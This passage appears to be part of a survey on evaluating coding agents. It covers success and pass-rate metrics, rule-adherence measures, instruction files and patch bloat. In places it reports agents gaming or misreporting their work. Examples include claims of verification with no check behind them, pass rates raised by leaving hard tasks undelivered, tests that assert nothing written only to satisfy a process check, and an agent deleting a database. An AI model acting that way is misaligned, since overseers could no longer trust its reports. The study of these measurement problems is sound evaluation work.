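DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the largest games and succeeded on 15. The weakest agent, MiniMax-M3, wrote larger games than Claude Opus 5. The two OpenAI models ran in Codex CLI and the others in Claude Code, so the harness may account for some of these differences. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both harnesses, it succeeded on 18 games in each, but only 10 of those games were the same in both. In Codex CLI, its games were 18% smaller and it produced 45% fewer output tokens.

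They also varied the conditions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code. With full access to tools, it succeeded on 18 games. When it couldn't run its games, it succeeded on between 6 and 9, although its pass rate on source checks stayed above 98%. At high reasoning effort, it succeeded on 19 games and passed 82.7% of the core checks. At maximum effort, it passed 86.7% but succeeded on only 18 games.

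Zhang and colleagues compute check pass rates only for games that reach evaluation, so an agent can raise its rate by failing to deliver the hard ones. With a cap of 30 turns, the agent finished only 10 of the 47 games, and those passed 94.0% of their core checks. With 120 turns, it finished all 47, but the pass rate fell to 86.7%. The number of strict successes, which counts an undelivered game as a failure, rose from 7 to 18.

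### Partial credit

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. In its example, a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is still better than one that fails immediately. Incomplete code can also be better than an immediate failure if a programmer is going to finish the job. Partial credit also lets evaluators compare agents on tasks that none of them completes. ProjDevBench gives partial execution scores, and SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend the same program, has separate strict, isolated and core solve rates.

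Deciding how much each part should count is difficult. A plain average over checks makes a feature with ten checks count ten times as much as a feature with one, however important each is to the user. Anthropic lists three ways to turn several grades into a verdict: require all of them to pass, require a weighted total above some threshold, or combine the two. Weights make each part's importance explicit, but someone has to choose them. Zhang and colleagues avoid the choice by reporting strict success and check pass rates side by side. That seems the better default, provided both measures cover the same tasks.

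### Whether agents test their own work

Evaluators can often tell from the trajectory whether an agent ran its own program. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build the same task-management service from descriptions in five formats. Each model made 15 attempts, and the harness logged whether it ran the demo script, which exercises the whole system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results from 1 to 10.

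| Model (study of August 2026) | Trials in which it ran the demo | Mean quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.35 |

Canedo calls the demo rate an effective proxy for capability, but demo rates and scores agree only roughly. GPT-5 scored higher than Haiku 4.5 while running the demo less often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never ran it, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the description consisted of TypeScript interfaces (code that declares which functions a program must offer), Flash's programs also got full marks from an automatic check of the architecture. That check read the code without running it, so the programs may still have crashed. The study covers one small system and models that are now old. Its more cautious practical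 advice is that if an agent did not run its own tests, somebody else should test the code before anyone relies on it.

In Luo and colleagues' study, newer agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of trials, although the harness included no instruction to do so. The study defined checks broadly, so even listing a file to confirm that it existed counted. The agents caught only 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired about half of the ones they caught. When an agent's checks found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

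That last figure depends on how good the solutions were before the check. If a share $a$ of first solutions is right, the agent passes a share $c$ of the right ones, and it catches a share $d$ of the wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{no error found}) = \frac{ac}{ac + (1-a)(1-d)} .$$

Qwen3.5-9B caught 70% of its wrong solutions, and GPT-5.5 caught 50%. But when a check found no error, the solution was right only 30% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5, mainly because only 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's first solutions were right. GPT-5.5's lower catch rate may not mean its checks were worse, because a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. These figures depend on how language model judges interpreted the trajectories. On 20 trajectories that people had also labelled, the three judges were fully right 77% to 87% of the time.

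Writing tests is an even weaker sign of success. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the tasks and resolved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. The researchers detected test files by name, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in other ways. Many of the files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one, so they were not tests in the usual sense. The researchers then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The models' behaviour changed on between 37% and 93% of the tasks, but the number of resolved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant.

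### Arguments over grading the path

Trajectories can help locate a failure. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) converts each trajectory into a standard list of actions and finds where a failed run departs from a successful one. This comparison also shows differences in wasted work between runs that resolved the task. It does not establish why a run failed, because the first visible difference may be a symptom of an earlier mistake.

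Evaluators can tell whether an agent had grounds for saying it was finished only by reading its trajectory. Submitting work is not evidence that it did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,750 trajectories in which one model submitted something in every trial and resolved 44%. Passing its own checks is not enough either. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose code passed their own checks before the independent grader rejected it.

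In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents mark their submissions as verified or unverified, and audited the "verified" ones. They counted a claim of verification as supported only if a relevant check followed the last change to the source code, whether or not the patch was correct. They therefore assessed the agent's report separately from its patch. Users need both assessments if they rely on the report to decide how carefully to review the patch.

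Grading the steps an agent takes can penalise good agents, because they take routes that nobody foresaw. Anthropic says that checking for specific tool calls in a set order is too rigid, and that it is often better to grade what the agent produced. If an evaluator had required a new test file on every task, GPT-5.2 would have failed nearly all of them. An agent can also pass such a check without doing useful work, for example by writing a test that asserts nothing, and developers who optimise for the check may encourage this.

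Trajectory checks may also measure the harness more than the model. In two tasks from *PhysCodeGym* (2026), agents in Codex CLI and Claude Code got the same request to build a scene and verify it. Codex CLI's standing instructions also encouraged testing, while Claude Code's recorded instructions stressed honest reporting of failed tests and skipped steps. The researchers suggest this may have contributed to the different results, but two cases can't establish it.

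Other laboratories' guidance gives more weight to the steps an agent takes. For simple tasks with one best solution, Mullen and Gunderman recommend strict checks, such as whether the agent called the test runner. For complex tasks, they prefer looser checks of whether the chosen steps solved the problem safely. Because single runs are noisy, they track pass rates over batches of runs. According to *Skill Creator V2 and Codex CLI* (2026), OpenAI's January 2026 guide to testing agents' skills separates goals for outcome, process, output style and efficiency.

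These recommendations serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mullen and Gunderman want to know which behaviour broke after a change to their harness. Anthropic's warning is about deciding whether an agent succeeded, and Anthropic still advises developers to read trajectories to find out whether the agent or the grader caused a failure. In a comparison between agents, a missing test run is a reason to inspect the submission more closely, but a working submission should still pass. If the user or the project explicitly required the test run, however, the agent has broken a rule even if its code works.

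## Measuring whether rules were followed

To count broken rules, an evaluator needs a list of the rules and a way to check each one. Both are harder to get than they sound. What the evaluator counts can also affect the score more than which agent is tested.

### Where rules come from and how to check them

The task text sets a coding agent's rules for one job, and the instruction file sets rules for all work in the repository. The existing code also implies unwritten conventions. Evaluators can check a rule from any of these sources with a script, a language model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. The table gives an invented example of each combination of source and method.

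| Source | Script | Model as judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | Keep lines under 80 characters | Write a plan before editing any file | Make the change easy to undo |
| Instruction file | Add no third-party packages | Explain every workaround in a comment | Don't over-engineer |
| Unstated convention | Return record IDs as numbers, as the existing code does | Handle errors the way nearby files do | Put new code where a maintainer would look for it |

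Many of the scripts are *linters*, programs that scan source code for style violations and likely mistakes. A script costs little to run and returns the same result every time, but it can only check exact rules. A judge can apply vaguer rules and can read the trajectory, which is the only record of whether the plan came before the edits.

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of automatic check with human verdicts. Agents build each of the benchmark's 100 projects over an average of seven rounds of requests, with about 13 rules to check in each round. Scripts check the exact rules, and an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges the rest. On a sample of 400 rule checks, the scripts agreed with people 92.1% of the time and the judge 92.4%, although the judge presumably had the harder rules.

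An error rate of 8% is still a problem for any score that requires every rule to be met. If in half of the errors the checker marks an obeyed rule as broken (roughly 5% to 6% of obeyed rules), an agent that obeys all 13 rules gets a perfect score only about half the time. The checks may also favour some agents. The models tested included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the scripts, and Wen and colleagues warn that a judge may prefer its own work.

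### Adherence and functional regression

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, measure adherence in two ways that are also common in other studies. Suppose an agent attempts $N$ tasks with $k$ rules each, and let $I_{ij}$ be 1 if its submission for task $i$ obeys rule $j$ and 0 if not. *Instruction-level adherence* is the share of rules obeyed, and *task-level adherence* is the share of tasks on which the agent obeyed every rule:

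$$A_{\text{instr}} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k} I_{ij}.$$

They are the counterparts of the check pass rate and strict success. A third measure, *functional regression*, shows what the rules cost in working software. If $S_0$ is the share of tasks solved without any added rules and $S_k$ the share solved with $k$ of them, then

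$$FR_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}.$$

For example, suppose an agent does four tasks with five rules each and obeys 5, 5, 4 and 2 of them. Its instruction-level adherence is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its task-level adherence is 2 out of 4, or 50%, because it obeyed all five rules in only two tasks. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without the rules and 46 with them, the regression is $(50-46)/50 = 8\%$, although the score fell by only 4 points. Dividing by the score without rules makes small changes look large for weak agents. When GPT-4o mini had to follow five rules on a set of contest problems, its regression was −12.8%, which looks like a large improvement. But it had solved only 22.3% of the problems without the rules, so the gain was less than 3 points. Evaluators should therefore report $S_0$ and $S_k$ along with the ratio.

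### Rules for single functions

SWE-IF, first released in 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, applies these measures to short Python programs. Zhong and colleagues started from more than 800 rules in the linter Ruff, added some about documentation, and narrowed the list to 30. One rule limits line length, and another limits the number of branches in a function. Each of the 30 rules has a script that returns pass or fail, and 27 of the scripts use Ruff.

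The researchers added five rules from a set of 30 to each of 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems. To choose them, a language model went through the set in random order and picked rules that were relevant to the task and did not contradict a rule already chosen. Thirty-one models then did the tasks in two ways. They either got all five rules with the task, or wrote a solution first and revised it as the rules arrived one by one. Seven models left too many contest answers incomplete, so the contest results cover the other 24.

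| Result with five rules | Practical tasks | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best task-level adherence, rules all at once | 46.75% (Claude 4 Opus) | 40.95% (GPT-5) |
| Best task-level adherence, rules one by one | 48.51% (GPT-5) | 50.14% (GPT-5) |
| Mean functional regression, rules all at once | 5.85% | 6.61% |
| Mean functional regression, rules one by one | 9.47% | 9.88% |

Each mean averages the results for individual models. Models obeyed more rules when they could revise for one rule at a time, but they also broke more working code. Zhong and colleagues write that success fell for every model, but their tables show exceptions. For example, Claude 4 Opus solved 2.08% more of the practical tasks with all five rules at once than it did without them.

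Task-level adherence is low mostly because a task counts only if all five of its rules are followed. Claude 4 Opus obeyed 85.6% of the individual rules on the practical tasks. If its violations were independent, it would obey all five on 46% of tasks ($0.856^5$), which is almost exactly the observed figure. Failures hardly cluster here, unlike in the browser games of GameASG-Bench, so a line that is too long does not make a missing comment more likely.

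The researchers removed rules that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time with no drop in the number of tasks it solved. The remaining rules are therefore difficult by design, and these scores do not estimate how often models obey the rules that programmers usually set. The models wrote single functions without a repository or tools, and the best of them date from 2025. An agent that can run the linter itself might do much better on the same 30 rules.

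Zhong and colleagues also tested whether adherence helps explain which models people prefer. They used coding ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers, based on more than 800,000 votes. For each model they computed a composite score

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)F,$$

where $A$ is adherence with one added rule and $F$ is the share of tasks solved without rules. On the practical tasks, the composite agreed best with the ratings at $\alpha = 0.4$ by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. By Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, the best weight was 0.7. Adherence alone had a Spearman correlation more than 0.1 higher than functional success alone. On contest problems, functional success alone was the better predictor.

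The researchers conclude that preference reflects a mixture of the two, but their test makes that result likely. They allowed weights of 0 and 1, so the best composite could not do worse than either measure alone, and they chose the weight on the same models they used to evaluate it. They do report a clear margin, but a stricter test would choose the weight on some models and then predict the ratings of others. LMArena's voters also never saw these rules, so adherence may correlate with votes only because strong models do well on both.

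### Rules for whole projects

Rules can reduce functional correctness much more on larger jobs. Dente, Satriani and Papotti, in *Constraint decay* (May 2026), had agents build the same web service from an empty directory in 80 variants, which differed only in the rules about its construction. The rules could require code in four separate layers, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. The service stores articles, comments and user profiles, and other programs use it through 19 fixed operations. Hidden tests sent the same requests to every finished service and made 291 checks on its replies, so the tests did not depend on how the agent had arranged the code.

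Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of these checks without the extra rules. On average, they passed 78% without the rules and 49% with all three kinds, a relative drop of nearly 40%. The best of them, MiniMax-M2.5 in the OpenHands harness, still passed 78.6% of the checks with all the rules, but only 8.3% of its attempts passed everything.

The agents rarely broke the rules outright. Dente and colleagues gave zero to any attempt that broke one, but removing this penalty changed each combination's result by at most 2.7 points. The usual failure was a service that had the prescribed structure but did not work properly, often because of faulty database queries. Measuring only adherence would have missed this problem.

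This is debatable evidence of a weakness at following rules. Requiring the database PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average and requiring SQLite by 14.3, compared with 9.1 for the layered structure and less than 2 for the database library. A required database also adds work, since an agent that is free to choose can presumably keep the data in memory. Because the rules made the task harder, any programmer would probably lose some points too. The models are also old by now, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5.2.

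Agents break more rules when they have many to follow and the work goes on for longer. In September 2026, Wen and colleagues reported results for eleven models in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 did best, obeying 80.4% of the rules, but it obeyed every rule in only 12.7% of rounds. That figure was 27.6% in the first two rounds of a project and 2.6% in the ninth and tenth. Some of this drop may be because earlier rules can stay in force as new ones arrive, which makes the list longer. But the share of rules obeyed also fell, from 85.8% to 76.1%.

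The two measures again rank some models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed fewer rules than Claude Opus 4.6 (71.0% versus 78.6%) but had more perfect rounds (11.1% versus 8.7%), because it started well and then declined quickly. Agents nearly always put files in the right place and used the right text encoding, but they did badly on numerical limits, multi-step workflows, and keeping names and programming style consistent across a project. Over many rounds, they followed rules in the instruction file better than rules in the user's messages, and they had the most trouble when a user replaced an earlier rule with a new one.

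The harness also affects adherence. When GLM-5.2 ran in OpenCode instead of Claude Code, its share of perfect rounds fell from 12.7% to 6.7%.

### Unwritten conventions and written rules

An evaluator must establish what an unwritten convention is before scoring adherence to it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, studied this with six coding choices that each have two acceptable answers, such as whether a web service returns a task's ID as a number or as text. Their hidden tests accept either answer. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI.

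In a repository without relevant examples, all four agents chose the same answer to each question in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then added six *endpoints*, each the code for one kind of request, that all used the opposite answer. The task text asked the agents to follow existing conventions without saying what they were. The agents followed the existing code and used the opposite answer, again in 359 of 360 trials.

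Real code is often inconsistent. In this repository, three endpoints handled tasks and three handled projects, and the agent had to add another task endpoint. When the two groups disagreed, agents followed the task endpoints 96% of the time. Even among the task endpoints, agents did not reliably follow the pattern with more examples. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single example in the file that lists tasks in 11 of 15 trials, but never followed the two examples in the other two files. An evaluator who defines the convention as whatever most of the repository does would therefore penalise agents for matching the code next to their own, even though many maintainers would prefer that they match it.

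Written rules can override the conventions in existing code. Zhu and colleagues made every existing endpoint contradict the answer they wanted, then counted a trial as a success if the agent gave that answer and passed the hidden tests. Without guidance, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 0 of 60 trials. Adding a code example to the task text raised the number of successes to 38, and a written rule raised it to 59. In a separate run, the rule worked in all 60 trials, whether it was in the task text or in the instruction file. In four open-source repositories, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

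This near-perfect adherence is compatible with the 80% that Wen and colleagues found for the best model. Zhu and colleagues tested one small, precise rule at a time and wrote in the rule that it took precedence over the existing code. Agents in Wen and colleagues' study had to follow about 13 rules at once, some of them vague or recently changed.

### Whether instruction files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because it found that instruction files do not significantly change how many tasks agents solve. The study tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written such files. The agents worked without a file, with a model-generated file and, on the new tasks, with the developers' file.

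Compared with working without a file, model-generated files lowered the resolve rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, though developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. With 138 tasks, the study could easily miss a small benefit. The effect on cost was clearer, as these averages for the new tasks show.

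| | No file | Model-generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: steps per task | 40.7 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: cost per task | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2: steps per task | 12.1 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2: cost per task | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |

Across the four agents, generated instruction files raised the cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks. With these files, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the tools the instructions recommended. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. The files therefore changed what the agents did, but these counts are not an adherence rate, because they leave out the occasions when an agent should have used `uv` and didn't.

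Both studies can be right because they measure success differently. If an instruction file specifies a certain format or tool but the hidden tests accept any, following the file perfectly does not change the resolve rate. In the four open-source repositories, nearly all trials passed the hidden tests with or without the rule, and only the count that included rule adherence changed. A flat resolve rate is therefore evidence against the claim that instruction files help agents solve tasks, but it does not show that the files are useless. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for special conventions rather than general descriptions of the repository, which did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

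It is less clear how instruction files affect the time and tokens an agent uses. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study, which measured working time and tokens for agents in the Codex family and found that instruction files made them more efficient. That study did not control for how the agent received the file. A harness can load the whole file at the start, which adds text to every prompt, or only tell the agent where to look things up. The contents of the file probably matter as well, since a file that requires more testing will take more time and tokens to follow.

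An evaluator could measure adherence to an instruction file directly with a tool such as *ContextCov* (2026), which turns the file into executable checks. It splits the file into separate rules, keeps the headings above each rule as context, and has a language model write a check in Python. Some checks examine the code or its architecture, and others monitor the agent's commands while it works. ContextCov also reports violations to the agent so that it can correct them. In a comparison of agents, this feedback has to be on for every agent or for none.

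### What to put in the denominator

ContextCov can run its code checks on the whole repository or only on the agent's changes. Checking the whole repository also counts violations that were there before the agent started. Checking only the changed lines can miss violations, for example when new lines push an old function over a length limit and the linter reports the problem at the function's first line. A better method is to run the checks before and after the agent's work and count the new violations.

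An empty submission breaks no prohibition. Most of SWE-IF's scripts pass any code in which Ruff finds nothing to report, and an empty file has no overlong lines and no functions with too many branches. Suppose agent X solves 80 of 100 tasks and obeys every rule on 60 of those, and on 10 of the 20 that it fails. Agent Y submits nothing on 50 tasks, solves 40 while obeying every rule, and breaks rules on the 10 others. Task-level adherence is 70% for X and 90% for Y. Counting only the solved tasks doesn't help, because X then gets 75% and Y gets 100%. The solution is to count a task only if the submission both works and obeys the rules, and to divide by all attempted tasks:

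$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \prod_{j=1}^{k} I_{ij},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the submission passes the hidden tests. By this measure, X gets 60% and Y gets 40%. Zhu and colleagues use a joint measure of this kind for their written rules. Rules about conduct need a separate count over all trials, including the failed ones, because an agent that deletes a database and then submits nothing has still done damage.

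Evaluators should state how many outputs they left out of an adherence rate, including those the checker couldn't classify. In one part of their study, Zhu and colleagues report that agents followed the nearby code in 945 of 945 cases. This excludes 12 trials that failed the tests and another 3 that fitted neither pattern. Dividing by all 960 trials gives 98.4% instead of 100%. The difference is small here, but an agent with many unclassifiable submissions could get a high rate from the few that remain.

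A script can count a rule as followed when the rule never applied. For example, one of SWE-IF's rules tells models to use the modern name for a certain type of error, and its script passes any program that doesn't mention such errors. Models followed nearly 100% of the rules on error handling. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such rules are easy because they concern specific, local pieces of code, but some of the passes may come from programs to which the rule didn't apply. To limit the problem, they left out rules that were irrelevant to the task, and two of them checked 500 of the selected rules and found them all relevant. However, a rule can be relevant to a task without applying to a particular solution.

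Checkers should therefore have three possible results: obeyed, broken and not applicable. If an agent obeys three of ten rules, breaks one and never encounters the other six, its adherence is 3 out of 4, or 75%, not the 90% it would get if the six counted as obeyed. Tasks where no rule applied should be left out of the average. However, an agent's choices affect which rules count. It could avoid a difficult rule about file access by not reading files. When comparing agents, it is safer to choose rules that every correct solution has to deal with, fix the list before any agent runs, and report the other rules separately.

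Rules may also conflict. If two of five rules do and both stay in the count, a perfect agent gets 80% at instruction level and 0% at task level. When the rules have an order of precedence, only the one that prevails should count. Likewise, when a user replaces a rule partway through a project, the evaluator should drop the old rule from later rounds, which is possible with a separate checklist for each round, as Wen and colleagues use. If the order of precedence is unspecified, the pair can count as one rule that either choice satisfies. SWE-IF never selects conflicting rules, which makes scoring simpler but leaves out a situation that agents face in real repositories.

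Finally, a rule may conflict with the hidden tests. One of SWE-IF's rules requires Python's newer `pathlib` functions in place of the built-in `open()`. Some tests replace `open()` with a stand-in so that they can run without real files. Code that follows the rule bypasses the stand-in, looks for a file that doesn't exist and crashes. Zhong and colleagues note this risk and advise against using the rule on code tested this way. Where the conflict still occurs, the agent must either fail the tests or break the rule. If it obeys the rule, the functional regression is partly due to a fault in the benchmark.

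To find these conflicts before the comparison starts, the evaluator can write one solution per task that obeys every rule and run the hidden tests on it. If the solution fails because of a rule, the evaluator should repair the test or remove the rule from that task for all agents. If neither is possible, the evaluator must remove the task from both $S_0$ and $S_k$, since otherwise the regression would compare two different sets of tasks.

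## Unneeded code and files in a single submission

An agent can pass every hidden test and obey every stated rule but still submit far more code and files than the task needed, because few projects list everything a submission should leave out. Some benchmarks include avoiding this bloat in their definition of success. Cognition's FrontierCode, for example, lists scope discipline among its criteria for a mergeable patch. A script can quickly count the lines in a submission, but the count doesn't show which ones the task needed.

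### Size and need

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of a patch in three ways: *total changes* (lines added plus lines deleted), *net changes* (lines added minus lines deleted) and *edited files* (files the patch modifies). A patch that adds 30 lines and deletes 20 has 50 total changes and 10 net changes. The paper compares successful patches from 28 systems on the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches for the same tasks. The median system had 122% more total changes, 81% more net changes and 13% more edited files.

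The harness had a large influence on these figures. Three of the systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| System | Total changes | Net changes | Edited files | Resolved patches with leftover test or reproduction edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +17.6% | −16.3% | −2.6% | 0 of 254 |
| AutoCodeRover | +20.8% | −10.5% | −0.7% | 0 of 231 |
| SWE-agent | +1,009% | +242% | +135% | 136 of 168 |

The last column counts patches that changed tests or contained scripts for reproducing the bug, which the researchers looked for by hand. Four of the 28 systems made more than ten times the developers' total changes, and at least 79% of each system's resolved patches contained such edits. The percentages also exaggerate the typical excess because they are averages of per-task ratios, so ten extra lines on a one-line fix count as much as a thousand on a hundred-line fix.

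Small additions can do more harm than large ones. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task to add a `header_rows` option to astropy, an astronomy library. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. When a reviewer model and a critic model discussed the work, the patch grew to 32 lines because the agent removed an existing variable and added a method that nobody had asked for. The longer patch failed the hidden tests. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) points out that even two patches with the same number of files, lines and functions may change different files or implement different designs.

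Need is easiest to measure when the smallest possible fix is known. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 correct Python functions and put one or two small bugs into each, so the minimal fix is to undo the damage. If $C$ is the damaged function, $G$ the minimal fix and $M$ the model's version, the excess is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C),$$

where $d$ is the number of names, operators and other symbols that have to change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If a fix needs one symbol out of 100 and the model changes 30, the excess is 0.29.

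In one case, GPT-5.4 repaired a one-line bug by deleting five lines and adding 60, mostly input checks and data conversion. Its repair and the one-line fix both passed all five tests. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of repairs. In 95% of the pairs with a clear majority, they found the repair with less excess over the minimal fix easier to review. But code beyond the minimal fix is not always unneeded. When the researchers inspected 100 repairs with a large excess, about 18% of the cases they could decide were valid alternative fixes.

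Zhu, Lim and Kan also found that agents' excess depends partly on instructions. When they asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 points. Results from Luo, Keung and colleagues seem to contradict this, since systems whose prompts asked for small patches had about as many extra changes as systems without such an instruction (+209% and +191%). However, those systems differed in many other ways, while Zhu, Lim and Kan changed only the prompt. Their result is therefore better evidence of the instruction's effect, though it comes from functions averaging ten lines and may not apply to whole repositories.

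### Counting unneeded files

Whole files are easier to judge than lines. Four counts need little more than a script and a quick inspection.

| Count | How to compute it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch files left behind | List the files that exist after the run but not before, including untracked ones, and pick out logs, temporary data and one-off scripts | Caches that tools create automatically look like leftovers |
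| Files never referenced | Follow imports and other references from the program's starting points, and list the new files that nothing reaches | Test runners and plug-in systems find files by name, without a reference |
| Duplicate modules | Compare new code with existing code, by its text or by the functions it calls | Similar code may serve different purposes, and a reworded copy can escape a comparison of text |
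| Unrequested documents | List new reports, summaries and guides, and check whether the task text or instruction file asks for them | A project may expect a changelog entry without saying so |

Duplicates take the most work to detect. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, check whether the agent's code calls an existing function that the reference solution uses, rather than comparing text. If the agent's code doesn't call that function but calls at least 80% of the functions that it calls, they count the code as a re-implementation. They found a duplicate in 13.8% of the projects in their benchmark after a single request. The method ignores functions that call fewer than three others, so it misses copies of simple helpers. In *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from agents had an average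 redundancy score of 0.287, compared with 0.153 for those from people. The agents and the people may have been working on different kinds of changes, which would affect the comparison.

Zhou and colleagues had coding agents write evaluation software for 20 other agents, then looked for three kinds of file that the finished programs never ran or referred to: report generators, tests and generators of reference answers. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only a general request to write an evaluation. The last three columns give the number of programs, out of 20, with an unused file of each kind.

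| Way of working | Mean lines | Mean files | Report generators | Tests | Answer generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 694 | 3.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent with source code only | 1,068 | 5.1 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Agent with source code and trajectories | 844 | 5.4 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| The same, but planning first | 1,902 | 8.6 | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| EvalAgent, the researchers' own system | 289 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

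Having the agent plan first produced the most unused files, 29 in total. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent planning without expert guidance tends to expand the task. These plans averaged 584 lines, compared with 134 for EvalAgent, whose instructions asked for a minimal working version with no extra scope.

The total depends heavily on whether unused tests count as dead code. Without them, the planning agent still has 14 unused files, but the count for the agent that saw only source code drops from 20 to 1. A test that the main program never runs can still be useful to someone who runs it by hand. The counts are also a minimum, because they cover only three kinds of file and leave out unused functions inside files that do run, so they don't measure how much of the planning agent's 1,902 lines was unnecessary.

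An evaluator who deletes unneeded files before grading loses information about what the agent left behind. In its study of what maintainers would merge, METR at first left agents' debugging files in the patches and told maintainers to ignore them. It later began deleting the files by hand because nobody had told the agents to remove them. That is a reasonable way to study the code itself, but METR published no count of the files, so its results don't show which models left more of them or how much work the clean-up took. The acceptance rates are for patches that a person had already tidied. Maintainers might have rejected more of the originals, or simply deleted the files themselves. METR could have kept this information with almost no extra work by recording the files before deleting them.

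### Necessity precision

For code inside a working patch, an evaluator can test need by removing things. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, a Microsoft study published in November, do this in five steps:

1. Take a patch that passes the hidden tests and split it into *blocks* of neighbouring changed lines. Changes separated by at most one unchanged line form a single block, and a new or deleted file is one block.
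2. Sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
3. Restore the original lines of one block and leave the rest of the patch in place.
4. Rerun the hidden tests. If any fails, the block is needed. If all pass, it is unneeded.
5. Put the block back and repeat for every other block.

*Necessity precision* is the share of blocks that are needed. If $U$ is the set of blocks and $n(u)$ is 1 when the tests fail without block $u$ and 0 when they pass, then

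$$NP = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} n(u).$$

The researchers give the example of a function, `parse_date`, that should return nothing when its input is empty but crashes instead. An agent's patch contains the fix, a check on the input's type, a debug logging line and a renamed variable. Of these four changes, only the fix makes the test fail when reverted, so the patch's necessity precision is 1/4.

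They apply the same procedure to the developers' patches. This matters because hidden tests don't check everything a developer wanted, so a low score could be due to incomplete tests rather than a bloated patch. Their main metric, $NP_{code}$, covers only code blocks. They report test edits separately because the SWE-bench grader replaces the project's test files with its own, so reverting an agent's tests cannot change the result.

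The size of the blocks affects the score. A working patch with a single code block always gets 1, however long the block is. If an agent replaces a whole function in one continuous edit, the block can contain 59 unneeded lines and the one line that fixes the bug, and the entire block counts as needed. Half of the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified have only one code block, as do 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

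Necessity precision also covers only the agent's own changes, so it can't detect old code that the agent should have deleted. *RepoClean* (2026) tests this kind of deletion separately by adding a project's deleted code back into a newer version and asking agents to remove it. Measures of a whole codebase, such as *verbosity* (the share of lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated) and *structural erosion* (the share of complexity in already complex functions), include old code, but one small patch barely changes them.

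### Agents' patches compared with developers'

Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 resolved trajectories from 18 models, all run in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. Most came from SWE-bench Verified, and the rest from DeepSWE, whose tasks are larger features in five programming languages. *Extra edits* in the table are unneeded blocks plus test edits that the grader could not assess.

| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
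|---|---|---|
| Resolved patches | 6,728 | 932 |
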